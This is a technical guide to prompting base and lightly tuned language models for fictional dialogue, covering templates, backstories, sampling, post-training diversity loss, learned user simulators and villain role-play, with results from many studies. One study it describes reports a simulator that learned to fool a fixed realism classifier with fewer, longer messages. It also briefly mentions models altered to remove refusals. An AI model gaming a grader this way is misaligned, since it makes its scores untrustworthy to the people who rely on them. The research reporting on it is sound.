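The experiment doesn't measure how often an unsteered base model writes such people. But it does imply that a prompt resembling a help desk or a coaching session will probably produce an assistant-like speaker from any base model, however clean its training data. A base model may help most with characters who are least like the assistant. For Llama's chat version, the traits furthest from its default included pettiness, sarcasm and flippancy.

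### A quick test for assistant phrases

A writer can test in an afternoon whether a particular checkpoint makes characters talk like a chat assistant. The writer drafts twenty openings in which ordinary people are talking and nobody is serving anybody, such as two sisters clearing out a garage or a boy arriving late for football practice. Each opening ends on a speaker's name. The writer then samples fifty continuations of each and counts stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to help", "Is there anything else", "Great question" and "I understand your frustration". For comparison, the writer runs the same test on the chat version of the model and counts the phrases in some published scripts.

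That makes 1,000 lines per model. If 1% of them contain a stock phrase, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because the fifty lines from each opening aren't independent. The test can therefore distinguish a rate of 1% from 4%, but not from 1.3%.

A second batch with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant" is worth running, since those labels should make the model draw on any chatbot text in its training data. If the phrase count jumps, the writer can solve much of the problem by avoiding the labels. Counting phrases won't catch characters who state every goal outright, so someone should also read a sample of the lines.

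### The document and its speakers

Since a base model continues its input, the prompt should be the start of a document in which the character would naturally speak. A script suits most scenes. An interview suits a character talking about their own life, and a forum thread suits people who argue in writing.

Kang and colleagues published the template they used for Reddit, which contains no instructions. It begins with the thread's title, followed by the original post. Each comment starts with the writer's username in square brackets and a colon. The prompt ends with the username of the person whose reply the researchers wanted, followed by a colon. If that person started the thread, the label marks them as the original poster, as it did earlier in the thread. The obvious continuation is a comment by that user.

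Their templates for task conversations also include what the speaker wants. The travel-planning prompt starts with a bulleted list of the user's goals, and the Cambridge booking prompt starts with a short statement of the goal. A fictional character's private motives could go in the same place. The character might blurt them out, but base models given the travel list mentioned only about one preference per turn.

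Labels should be names or roles in the story, such as "Deckhand", and each speaker should keep the same label throughout. This helps the model keep track of who is speaking and lets the software recognise where a turn ends. The prompt should stop right after the final label, without a trailing space. In most models the space is part of the next word's token, so ending the prompt with a space produces a token sequence that was rare in training.

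### Example exchanges

Examples guide a base model the way instructions guide a chat model. They establish how long a turn is, how rude characters are to each other and how a conversation ends. *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that a handful of examples could be enough to produce a whole dataset.

The first author spent about 45 minutes writing ten everyday conversations between two speakers. A "recipe" before each conversation named the topic and gave some background, for instance that Alice loves cats and Bob is more of a dog person. To generate a new conversation, the team prompted the model with three of the ten, chosen at random, along with their recipes and a new recipe at the end. The model wrote the entire conversation. The team tried GPT-J 6B, GPT-NeoX 20B and OPT-30B, and used OPT-30B for their main dataset of 5,592 conversations.

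Crowdworkers rated 200 conversations from each source on a scale of 1 to 5. DailyDialog and Topical Chat, the comparison datasets, are collections of dialogue by people.

| Source | Interesting | Coherent | Natural | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.82 | 4.63 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 3.81 | 4.40 | 4.63 | 4.35 |
| GPT-J 6B | 3.96 | 4.49 | 4.86 | 4.36 |
| DailyDialog | 3.44 | 4.51 | 4.85 | 4.57 |
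| Topical Chat | 4.55 | 4.39 | 4.92 | 4.87 |

OPT-30B roughly matched the human collections, and 95% of its conversations stayed on the topic in the recipe. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the four scores moved by 0.13 to 0.23 points when raters scored OPT-30B again with handwritten examples in a second comparison. The conversations were friendly chats about pets and hobbies, and the raters didn't judge whether Alice sounded different from Bob.

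The second comparison tested whether the examples had to be handwritten. Chen and colleagues replaced the handwritten conversations, which had taken three-quarters of an hour to write, with a similar amount of dialogue from DailyDialog or Topical Chat. Raters found that the handwritten examples gave the most coherent, natural and on-topic results, although Topical Chat examples did slightly better on interest and consistency.

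#### Three speakers

The same method worked with a third speaker, Claire. Raters scored the synthetic conversations higher on all six measures than excerpts from a collection of online group chats and scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. The naturalness scores were 4.47 for the synthetic conversations, 3.69 for *Friends* and 2.69 for the group chats.

That comparison favors the model. The group-chat excerpts were 8 to 12 turns taken at random from sessions of about 500, often with more than three people talking, and the sitcom scenes were missing their visuals and acting. The result shows that a base model can keep three speakers comprehensible for a dozen turns, but not that it writes better comedy than *Friends*.

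The synthetic speakers were also suspiciously alike, averaging 12.2, 12.2 and 13.5 words per turn and using similarly wide vocabularies. Raters gave the conversations 4.89 for balanced participation, the highest score of all, but in a story some characters should hardly speak.

#### What goes wrong, and how many examples to use

Chen and colleagues read the lowest-scoring conversations. In all three that raters called completely inconsistent, the speakers appeared to swap roles partway through, with one continuing the other's story. In another conversation, the topic was cotton candy but the model wrote about cancer. Role swaps matter more in fiction than in small talk, because readers notice immediately when a character says another character's lines, such as a detective giving the suspect's confession.

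Three examples are enough to start with. Chen and colleagues used three, as did Zhu and colleagues. A character with an unusual way of speaking may need more, perhaps up to ten. The examples should show the character in different moods and situations. If a gruff character refuses something in every example, the model will probably have them refuse everything.

It's also better to draw examples at random from a pool, as Chen and colleagues did, than to reuse the same three, because a base model sometimes copies phrases from its examples. A pool of ten gives 120 different sets of three. Varying the examples doesn't always make the output more varied, at least in chat models. When Zhu and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, the emails became more varied but the maths problems less so.

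### A backstory in the character's own words

A list of traits fits too many people to keep a character consistent between scenes. A backstory told by the character fits fewer people and also shows the model how the character talks. The method comes from *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024), which used it to simulate people answering opinion surveys.

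"Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories" collects about 10,000 life stories by asking a language model "Tell me about yourself" without specifying who should answer. In one story, a narrator in their sixties remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. To survey one of these narrators, the paper puts their story in the prompt before the survey questions, so that the model continues as the same person.

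They kept the opening question plain because complex or academic language led the model to produce more educated speakers. Headings and stage directions probably have the same effect, so a prompt for a dockworker shouldn't open like a literary essay. They also advise against having a chat model write the backstory. They report that chat models wrote short, evasive and vague ones, but give no figures.

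To test the method, they had base models answer questions from three Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared backstories with two shorter descriptions of each person, a biography assembled by rule and a list of questions and answers about traits such as age and income. They scored the results by Wasserstein distance, which measures how many simulated answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the human results. Zero is a perfect match, and two random halves of the human sample were 0.06 to 0.09 apart.

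With Llama 3 70B, backstories came slightly closer to the human answers than the list or the biography on all three surveys. On the first survey, backstories scored 0.227, compared with 0.238 for the list and 0.254 for the biography (lower is closer). With Mixtral 8x22B, the short biography came closer than freely written backstories on two of the three surveys. The paper's statement that backstories consistently outperformed the alternatives on every measure is therefore too strong.

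A backstory that contradicts the rest of the prompt can evidently be worse than no backstory. The team normally gave each simulated participant a backstory whose narrator had similar demographics. When they assigned backstories at random instead, Llama's distance on the first survey rose from 0.227 to 0.270, a worse result than either short description produced.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, made the stories longer by interviewing the base model. They asked open-ended questions from an oral-history project and kept all earlier answers in the prompt. The interviews averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000. Over that length, the model sometimes contradicted itself or produced irrelevant text. A narrator born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, and one answer included a credit for hurdy-gurdy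 sounds from a sound-effects website. Kang and colleagues used a chat model to reject answers like these.

Moon and colleagues (2026) also used money-sharing games to compare interviews with short descriptions as prompts. In one human study, Democrats gave 0.66 more to their own side and Republicans 0.65 more. Mixtral 8x22B came close to these results with interviews (0.70 and 0.60) but fell well short with a list of questions and answers (0.26 and 0.22). In a different game, a short biography came closer than interviews did. Human Democrats showed a gap of 2.11, while Mistral-Small-24B produced 2.20 with the biography and 1.49 with interviews.

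All this evidence concerns opinions and choices, not how people talk. For fiction, the case for a backstory rests more on common sense, because a few hundred words in a character's own voice give the model something to imitate.

An interview is also a convenient place to establish facts. To set the date, Moon and colleagues had the interviewer ask what year it was and wrote the answer, such as 2007, into the prompt. A writer could establish a character's debts the same way, or what she knows about a murder. When a draft introduces a new fact that the writer wants to keep, that fact should also go into the prompt, because the model has no memory of the character beyond the text it is given.

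The backstory can be short if the examples already show the same character speaking. Kang and colleagues report in their paper on tandem models that brief samples of a person's dialogue also get a base model to speak as that person.

### Temperature, stopping and cutting

At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, z. The software divides the scores by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities:

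pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at that temperature, those probabilities become about 69%, 26% and 5% at 0.7.

Nucleus sampling also reduces odd choices. At p = 0.92, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 92% and throws away the rest.

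Zhu and colleagues sampled their base model at a temperature of 0.7. Moon, Kang and their colleagues used 1.0 to write backstories in all three of their persona papers, and explained in the 2026 paper that they did so to stay faithful to the text the model learned from. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling with p = 0.92.

These researchers were writing maths problems, life stories and small talk, so their settings are only starting points for fiction. Base models seem to choose improbable words more often than people do, which is a reason to exclude the least likely words when sampling. A reasonable first attempt is a temperature of 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 0.92, lowering the temperature if most drafts are unusable. Setting it too low would lose the variety that justified using a base model.

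When a writer wants only one line from a character, a base model will usually go on to write the other person's reply and continue the conversation. The remedy is a stop string, a piece of text that makes the software halt generation when it appears. Kang and colleagues used strings that mark a new turn, such as the next speaker's label or the start of another thread. They then removed any repeated label at the start, cut everything after the first utterance and discarded empty replies. Cutting everything after the first utterance is worthwhile even with good stop strings, because the model may invent a speaker whose label they don't include.

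Chen and colleagues let the model write whole conversations, which takes less compute because the model processes the long prompt once per conversation instead of once per line. Writing one turn at a time takes more compute but lets the writer sample several drafts of each line and choose between them. It also keeps one bad line from spoiling everything after it. Most modern serving software can reuse its processing of the start of a prompt if that part doesn't change, so putting a fixed backstory before the rotating examples saves compute.

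### An invented example: the ferry pilot

Suppose a writer needs lines for Baines, a curt ferry pilot who refuses to take a late passenger. The invented prompt below is written as a radio play, which gives Baines a reason to talk about herself at length and then to be curt with other people. Her opening speech is the backstory, and the next three scenes are the examples.

```
LAST BOAT TO HALLICK
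A radio play

SCENE ONE. The wheelhouse, early. BAINES is alone.

BAINES. I've had this boat thirty-one years. My uncle had it before me and he was worse. There's a sandbar across the harbour mouth and I want four foot of water on it or I don't go. So the last boat goes when the board says. I waited once for a wedding party. We sat on the sand till two in the morning and the bride was sick in my locker. I don't wait now. My sister, who lives inland, says I could be nicer about it.

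SCENE TWO. The slipway, Monday.

WOMAN WITH BICYCLE. Is there room for this?
BAINES. If you hold it.
WOMAN WITH BICYCLE. The whole way?
BAINES. It's nine minutes.

SCENE THREE. The slipway, Tuesday. Rain.

BOY. My gran says you knew my grandad.
BAINES. I did.
BOY. What was he like?
BAINES. Owed me a winch. Mind that rope.

SCENE FOUR. The wheelhouse, Wednesday.

DECKHAND. They're giving out a gale for tonight.
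BAINES. Who is?
DECKHAND. The radio.
BAINES. Look out the window, then tell me what the radio says.

SCENE FIVE. The slipway, Thursday. The board says 5:40. It is 5:42
and the ramp is up. A MAN runs down with a suitcase.

MAN. Wait! I'm here, I'm here. You haven't even left.
BAINES.
```

Only the last scene contains a latecomer. If the examples included another refusal, the model could copy it. The examples also show Baines being gruff in different ways, and with the boy she's almost kind. In a real project, the writer would prepare about ten such scenes and draw three for each prompt.

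The stop strings would be a line break followed by "MAN." and a line break followed by "SCENE". The three drafts below are invented too, but a base model could write drafts like these.

- Draft 1: "Ramp's up. Half six tomorrow."
- Draft 2: "I've left. Boat's just catching up. There was a bride in the locker for less than that, so you can see how it is with sand."
- Draft 3: "Please, I only need two minutes, my wife's over there. Music for this episode was by the Hallick Players."

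"Ramp's up" is usable as it stands. Baines refuses without apologising or explaining the tide, which a chat model would probably have had her do.

The draft about the bride starts with a better joke but then makes two mistakes. The bride was sick in the locker, but the draft has her shut in it, and the remark about sand would confuse a man who hasn't heard the opening speech. A writer willing to edit could still get a good line from it.

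The draft that begins "Please" is bad because Baines argues the passenger's side, the same kind of role swap that Chen and colleagues found, and because the line ends with a programme credit. Stop strings don't remove the credit because it doesn't start with a label, and cutting after the first utterance doesn't remove it because it's on the same line as the utterance.

Draft 1 also adds a boat at half past six, which wasn't in the prompt. If the writer keeps the line, they have to add the boat to the prompt before generating more of Baines's dialogue.

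## Using lightly tuned and less safety-tuned models

A base model may write a good line for Baines in one draft and give her the passenger's line in the next. A writer who reads every draft can tolerate such errors. They're a bigger problem when a character has to converse live with another program, or when a dataset needs a hundred thousand turns and nobody will read most of them.

Models between a raw base model and a full chat model include checkpoints that developers saved partway through assistant training and base models tuned on human dialogue. Either kind is worth trying when conversations must run unattended or when a character has to pursue a goal over many turns. A raw base model is better when someone will select from the drafts. It's also better when there is no human dialogue in a suitable style to tune on, because tuning makes every character more like the people in the tuning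 data.

### Where post-training loses variety

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well, such as correct maths solutions. If most of the variety in the model's output disappears at one stage, a writer could use the checkpoint from just before that stage.

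In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for that stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between outputs, which, unlike embedding similarity, is higher when outputs are more varied.

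The checkpoints belong to three lines. The Think models were trained to reason at length before answering, using about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on data from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, as a share of the original.

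| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came at SFT, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the use of only two teachers. The Instruct line appears to have lost less at SFT and more at DPO. However, its SFT stage began from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model, so variety rose during that stage, from 38% of the base level to 62%. The table therefore doesn't show what broad SFT would do to a fresh base model. It does suggest that training on answers from many sources can restore some of the variety lost by training on answers from two.

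Among these checkpoints, the Instruct model after SFT is the obvious one to try for dialogue, since it should follow directions and has nearly twice the variety of the finished model. The Think model after SFT has no such advantage. For other model families, a writer needs to know both the training stage and whose answers the model imitated.

The RL-Zero models' stories were about as varied as the base model's, but no better. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, and the models' training had no reward for good stories. The finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 distinct ones by the Vendi score, against 6.9 for the base model. The test sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base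 model, so it probably understates how varied the base model's stories can be.

On the story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told much the same story in many different wordings, so counting different words would have been a misleading measure of how varied its stories were.

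Losing some variety does no harm, because part of what training removes is wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the fall in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Dialogue has no answer key, so researchers can't separate harmful from harmless losses as neatly.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety didn't recover, apart from a slight rise on stories. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use can't fix it on their own. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they removed only the reasoning part of the format.

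### The effect of the chat template

Another part of the format is the chat template, a set of markers that software puts around each message to separate the user's turns from the model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same instructions with and without the template. For the story tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts.

The bare instruction produced more variety than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons (five models on nine tasks). The average distance between Llama 3 8B's completions of short everyday stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news items, the items generated with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced items about sport, health and politics.

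They then tried replacing the special markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant". This helped, but the results were still much less varied than with no labels. They think the labels trigger the behavior the model learned in its assistant training, which commits it early to a narrow set of answers. In support, they found that the template made the model's first few words more predictable. Writers who prompt a chat model with a script therefore have a good reason to label the speakers with names from the story.

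Without the template, a chat model may extend the instruction instead of carrying it out, or keep writing after it should have stopped, and both would raise a variety score. The scores also come only from chat models, so they don't show how much removing the template narrows the gap with base models.

One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, is an intermediate checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning. Even with its template, it scored 0.52 on a set of creative story prompts, while the other four scored between 0.31 and 0.37. The models differ in many other ways, but the result fits the Olmo evidence that an SFT checkpoint can be a good compromise.

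A writer who already has an open chat model can test this easily by pasting in the Baines script as plain text, with the same stop strings as for a base model. Hosted chat services usually can't be used for this test because they add the chat template automatically.

### Preserving variety with annotations

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) describe another option for developers who control the whole of training in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They first had base and chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used a judge model to label features such as each story's location, genre and main character. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but variety fell with size among the chat models, and prompts designed to encourage variety did not close the gap.

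In their own training runs, variety fell as they added more instruction examples. This is an argument for tuning on few examples, though they trained on a narrow range of assistant answers. Training on human dialogue with many kinds of speaker might reduce variety less.

Their proposal is to separate what a response is about from how the model writes it. The target is

P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

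where x is the prompt, y is the response and z is its subject matter. R is the base model's spread of possible subjects for that prompt, which training should leave alone. Q is the way a post-trained model would write about a given subject, which training should improve. The formula has the same shape as the mixture of speakers that Kang and colleagues proposed, with subjects in place of people.

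The developer adds a short annotation to the start of each pretraining document. One annotation, for a scene from an old novel, gives the topic as family relationships and the action as departure, and lists the characters. The post-training examples have annotations too, but the developer leaves them out of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Post-training therefore teaches the model to write the response but not to choose its subject. When given a prompt, the model first writes an annotation and then a response to match.

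On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between standard fine-tuning and the base model. Because the same weights produce both annotations and responses, the distribution of annotations can shift even when they are left out of the loss, but this result suggests that it stayed fairly close to the original.

Few people who write dialogue can use this method, since it has to begin in pretraining. The annotations also describe events and subjects, which would help a model generate different scenes for Baines but wouldn't make her sound different from the deckhand. A version for characters would need to label how people talk.

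### Tuning a base model on human turns

Most builders can afford smaller-scale training. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b in 227 hours on four workstation graphics cards, and their recipe is a good one to follow for anyone with a collection of human dialogue.

They began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. They split the data by person, so nobody in the test set appeared in the training data. The training set produced about 1.05 million examples, in which the model is given the conversation up to some point and trained to write the person's next message. After the last reply, the correct output is a special marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people leave.

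Every example also starts with a summary of what the person wants, written by GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues found that they couldn't direct the model towards a task without a summary, but that the model simply repeated the summary if it was complete. They settled on a summary that states the broad goal and leaves out the specifics, so that the model has to use its own words. For the man at the ferry, the summary might be "wants to cross tonight and doesn't want to say why".

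UserLM-8b was much better than chat models at ending conversations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real endings it caught and the share of its endings that were right, was 64 out of 100, while no chat model scored above 15. Pangram, an AI-text detector, gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real messages and 0 to 3% for the chat models' messages.

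Starting from the base model worked much better than starting from the chat version. Naous and colleagues repeated the training from the chat version of Llama 3 8B and measured perplexity (lower is better) on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The model that started from the chat version scored 27.25. The one that started from the base version scored 14.92 even without the summary of the person's goal, and 7.42 with it. The researchers suspect that assistant training moves a model away from the way people write, so tuning has to change it more.

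Before tuning, though, the base version of Llama 3 8B had higher perplexity than the chat version on the human messages in WildChat, 48 against 21 with the goal included. Kang and colleagues found the reverse with plain transcripts. A likely reason for the difference is that Naous and colleagues used a chat format the base model had never learned. A base model's weak result in an unfamiliar format is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do after tuning.

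UserLM-8b can't play a ferry pilot as it stands, because it learned from people typing requests to ChatGPT and imitates those users in general rather than any particular person. When Naous and colleagues had it bring programming problems to an assistant, it also often added requirements that weren't in the goal it was given, such as a name for the function. In fiction, it might similarly give a character a brother or a debt that the writer hadn't planned.

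The training method should be easier to reuse than the model itself. A developer with the rights to a few thousand scripts could write one line describing what each character wants in each scene, then train a base model to produce that character's next line. With an end marker in the training data, the model could also learn when a character walks out. The tuned model would pick up the style of the scripts, so sitcoms would be poor training data for a murder mystery.

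### Learned users as training partners

Sounding human is useful only if it serves the dialogue's purpose. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this for assistants that learn by talking to simulated users.

One study used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small chat model, Qwen2.5 3B, each with a different simulated user. One simulated user was Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, prompted to act as a person. Another was the same 14B model fine-tuned on human turns from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

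The assistant trained with the learned user won 58.1% of comparisons against the initial model (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with a chat model role-playing the user. The assistant trained with the role-playing chat model won only 50.6% against the initial model, so that training brought no detectable benefit.

On WildBench, an automated test, giving the role-playing user random personas, such as an impatient one, narrowed its gap with the learned user. Using a larger, newer model to play the role didn't produce a significant further gain, but enlarging the learned user did. WildBench may have favored the learned user because the test draws on the same source as that user's training data, but the study with people doesn't have this problem.

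The learned user started as a chat model, so these results are evidence for using human data rather than base models. They also measure the assistants, not the dialogue itself. Suh and colleagues credit the learned user's realism, but it was also less cooperative and less predictable, and either trait might make it a better training partner even if it weren't realistic. For role-play datasets, the result applies most directly to the person talking to the character. Kuaishou's lab used a chat model for that part and struggled to make it realistic, so a learned user is a natural replacement.

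### Staying on task

Learned user simulators have trouble staying on task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* and released UserLM-2.0 as an improvement. They gave each simulator 2,000 goals and counted a conversation as valid only if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended the conversation, and avoided copying the goal, repeating itself or taking on the assistant's role. The conversation also had to get past at least one of three detectors of simulated text.

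| Simulated user | Share of goal conveyed | Passed a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 86.1% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' learned user | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, SFT only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

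The first two rows also show that models from 2026 still sound like assistants when they play users, even with prompts modelled on those of Naous and colleagues. They still reveal too much in their first message. Real users conveyed 56% of their goal in that message, while the two prompted chat models in the comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, conveyed 70 to 77%.

Gul and colleagues first tuned a model on human turns and then used RL with the reward

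reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is either 1 or 0, and a simulated user that repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant scores 0. Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulated user conveys. Termination gives a small bonus for ending the conversation after conveying the whole goal and a penalty for ending it earlier. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the simulated user's turns as a real person's, and 0 otherwise.

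They had to retrain that classifier every 25 steps because, in early experiments, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool a fixed one by writing fewer and longer messages. Replacing the classifier with a chat model as judge also worked badly. Only 14.0% or 24.5% of the resulting conversations passed a detector, depending on how the judge scored them, compared with 42.0% when training did not reward naturalness at all. Anyone who tries to improve a character model by having a chat model grade its realism should expect the same problem.

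The paper's claim that RL kept the model's naturalness is doubtful. The strictest detector, trained separately to recognise each simulator, gave conversations an average 25.3% chance of being real before RL and 9.4% after. A general detector's average fell from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram's rose, from 50.7% to 59.2%. The overall pass rate rose slightly even though the other scores fell, because a conversation needs to get past only one detector.

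UserLM-2.0 also does much better with simple goals. When it had one piece of information to convey, 91% of its conversations were valid, but when it had seven, only 13% were. If fiction is similar, a model like this could handle a character who wants one thing from a scene, but it would often fail in a complicated negotiation.

Unlike UserLM-8b, UserLM-2.0 started from a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it beat its predecessor even before RL. But its training conversations were more recent and all had several turns, and the test goals came from the same collection, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier one in favour of base models. Still, the case for starting from a base model rests mainly on one comparison by Naous and colleagues, so trying both makes sense for a builder with the computing time.

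### Cruel and deceitful characters

Assistant habits do the most harm to characters who lie, scheme or put themselves first. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested chat models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels were moral paragons such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* (level 1), flawed but good characters (level 2), egoists (level 3) and villains (level 4). The prompt cast the model as an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the scene.

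A judge model then listed every point at which the performance didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character spoke. A performance of four turns with one lapse rated 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.8.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing the character. Letting models reason first made almost no difference.

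In one scene, two scheming rulers in a fantasy novel try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Claude's characters were hostile, but they said everything outright, just as a simulated tourist recites a list of preferences.

### Whether safety training is the cause

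Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty playing villains to safety training, which teaches them to be honest and harmless. Some of their results fit this explanation. Score deductions were larger on average for characters' negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16). The Claude models, which the paper describes as known for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains, although they were near the top of a general leaderboard.

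This is a correlation between finished products that differ in size, data and every stage of training. The paper relies on the Claude models' reputation for safety training and doesn't measure how much each model received. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-max scored lowest, below every Claude model, and the paper doesn't single out either for strong safety training.

The details also fit poorly with the idea that the problem is a reluctance to write harmful content. By far the largest drop in scores was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists. If reluctance were the problem, one would expect the largest drop at the villains, since a selfish character seldom needs to say anything dangerous. Among the villains, those described as loyal had larger deductions (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33). Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, who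 is violent and impulsive, was one of the easiest villains.

A broader explanation is that training a model to be helpful and open makes it bad at writing characters who are neither. That would account for the egoists, and it would apply even to a model with no safety training. Deceit may also just be hard to write, because the writer has to track what each character knows and what each is pretending. The judge was also a language model and could have had trouble recognising a good liar.

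A direct test would give two copies of one base model the same instruction training, add safety examples for only one of them, and have people read both versions of the same villains. The comparison by Yi and colleagues is no substitute for this test, and it included no base models. A less safety-tuned model is therefore an option to try for villains, but it isn't known to improve them. Some people distribute chat models altered to remove refusals, but such a model may still write a scheming villain as one who just shouts, and removing refusals also removes a protection that matters in any product open to the public.

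### The safety cost of villain dialogue

There is more direct evidence for the reverse effect, that of villains on safety. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on role-play data from RoleBench, a collection largely written by stronger language models. They marked 21 of its 95 characters as villains, including Hannibal Lecter and Freddy Krueger, and varied the villains' share of the training data from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. Every version of the training set had 25,458 examples.

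As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model got better scores for knowing its role, keeping to a character's style and acting like a hostile character, but worse scores for offensiveness and bias. The total stayed fixed and only the mix changed, so this is reasonable evidence that the villain dialogue caused both changes. It doesn't show that safety training makes models worse at playing villains, because testing that would require the reverse experiment.

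The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, such as whether a remark is offensive. A model with a lower score got worse at answering those questions, but it may not have become more likely to insult people. A builder who trains on villain dialogue should therefore also test the finished model by talking to it out of character. Labelling every line with its speaker is a sensible precaution because it lets later users of the dataset reduce the villains' share. A toxicity filter is less precise and may delete the lines that make a villain convincing.

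Tang and colleagues also found that a model can become safer without getting worse at role-play. They trained a model to estimate, before each reply, how safe and how true to character that reply should be, and gave it extra training on risky questions to villains. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised Llama 3 8B's average role-play score from 0.593 to 0.633 and its average safety score from 0.550 to 0.649. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, safety rose from 0.645 to 0.722, but role-play fell from 0.673 to 0.644.

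A model can score well and still produce lines that a writer wouldn't use. In one of Tang and colleagues' sample conversations, their Joker is asked whether there is a line he won't cross, and he replies that he won't hurt children or target the innocent. They present this as safer and still in character, but a writer who wanted the Joker would probably cut it.

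## Screening drafts for incoherence, toxicity and ignored instructions

A writer will notice that the Joker's line is wrong, but a dataset can contain tens of thousands of drafts, so software has to catch most of the bad ones. Drafts from base models go wrong in three main ways: they make no sense in the scene, they are abusive when nothing in the scene calls for it, or they ignore what the writer asked for. The measured failure rates come from simulated users and continuations of short test prompts, so the rates for fiction could be quite different.

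### Incoherence

An incoherent draft may depart from the scene, as when Baines's line turned into a programme credit. It may also give a character someone else's line, repeat an earlier turn, contradict the facts or drop the character's goal. Kang and colleagues name two of these problems as weaknesses of base models (replies that don't belong in the conversation and intentions that fade over a long context) but give no rates for either. Zhu and colleagues show a base model writing a maths problem and then answering it incorrectly. A similar error in dialogue might be a ferry pilot saying the boat is full and then offering a seat.

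The closest thing to a measurement for an untuned base model is in *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote the user's next message in real chatbot conversations, and a judge model scored how well each message fitted the conversation. The base version of Llama 3 8B, prompted with six examples, scored 25 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 81.

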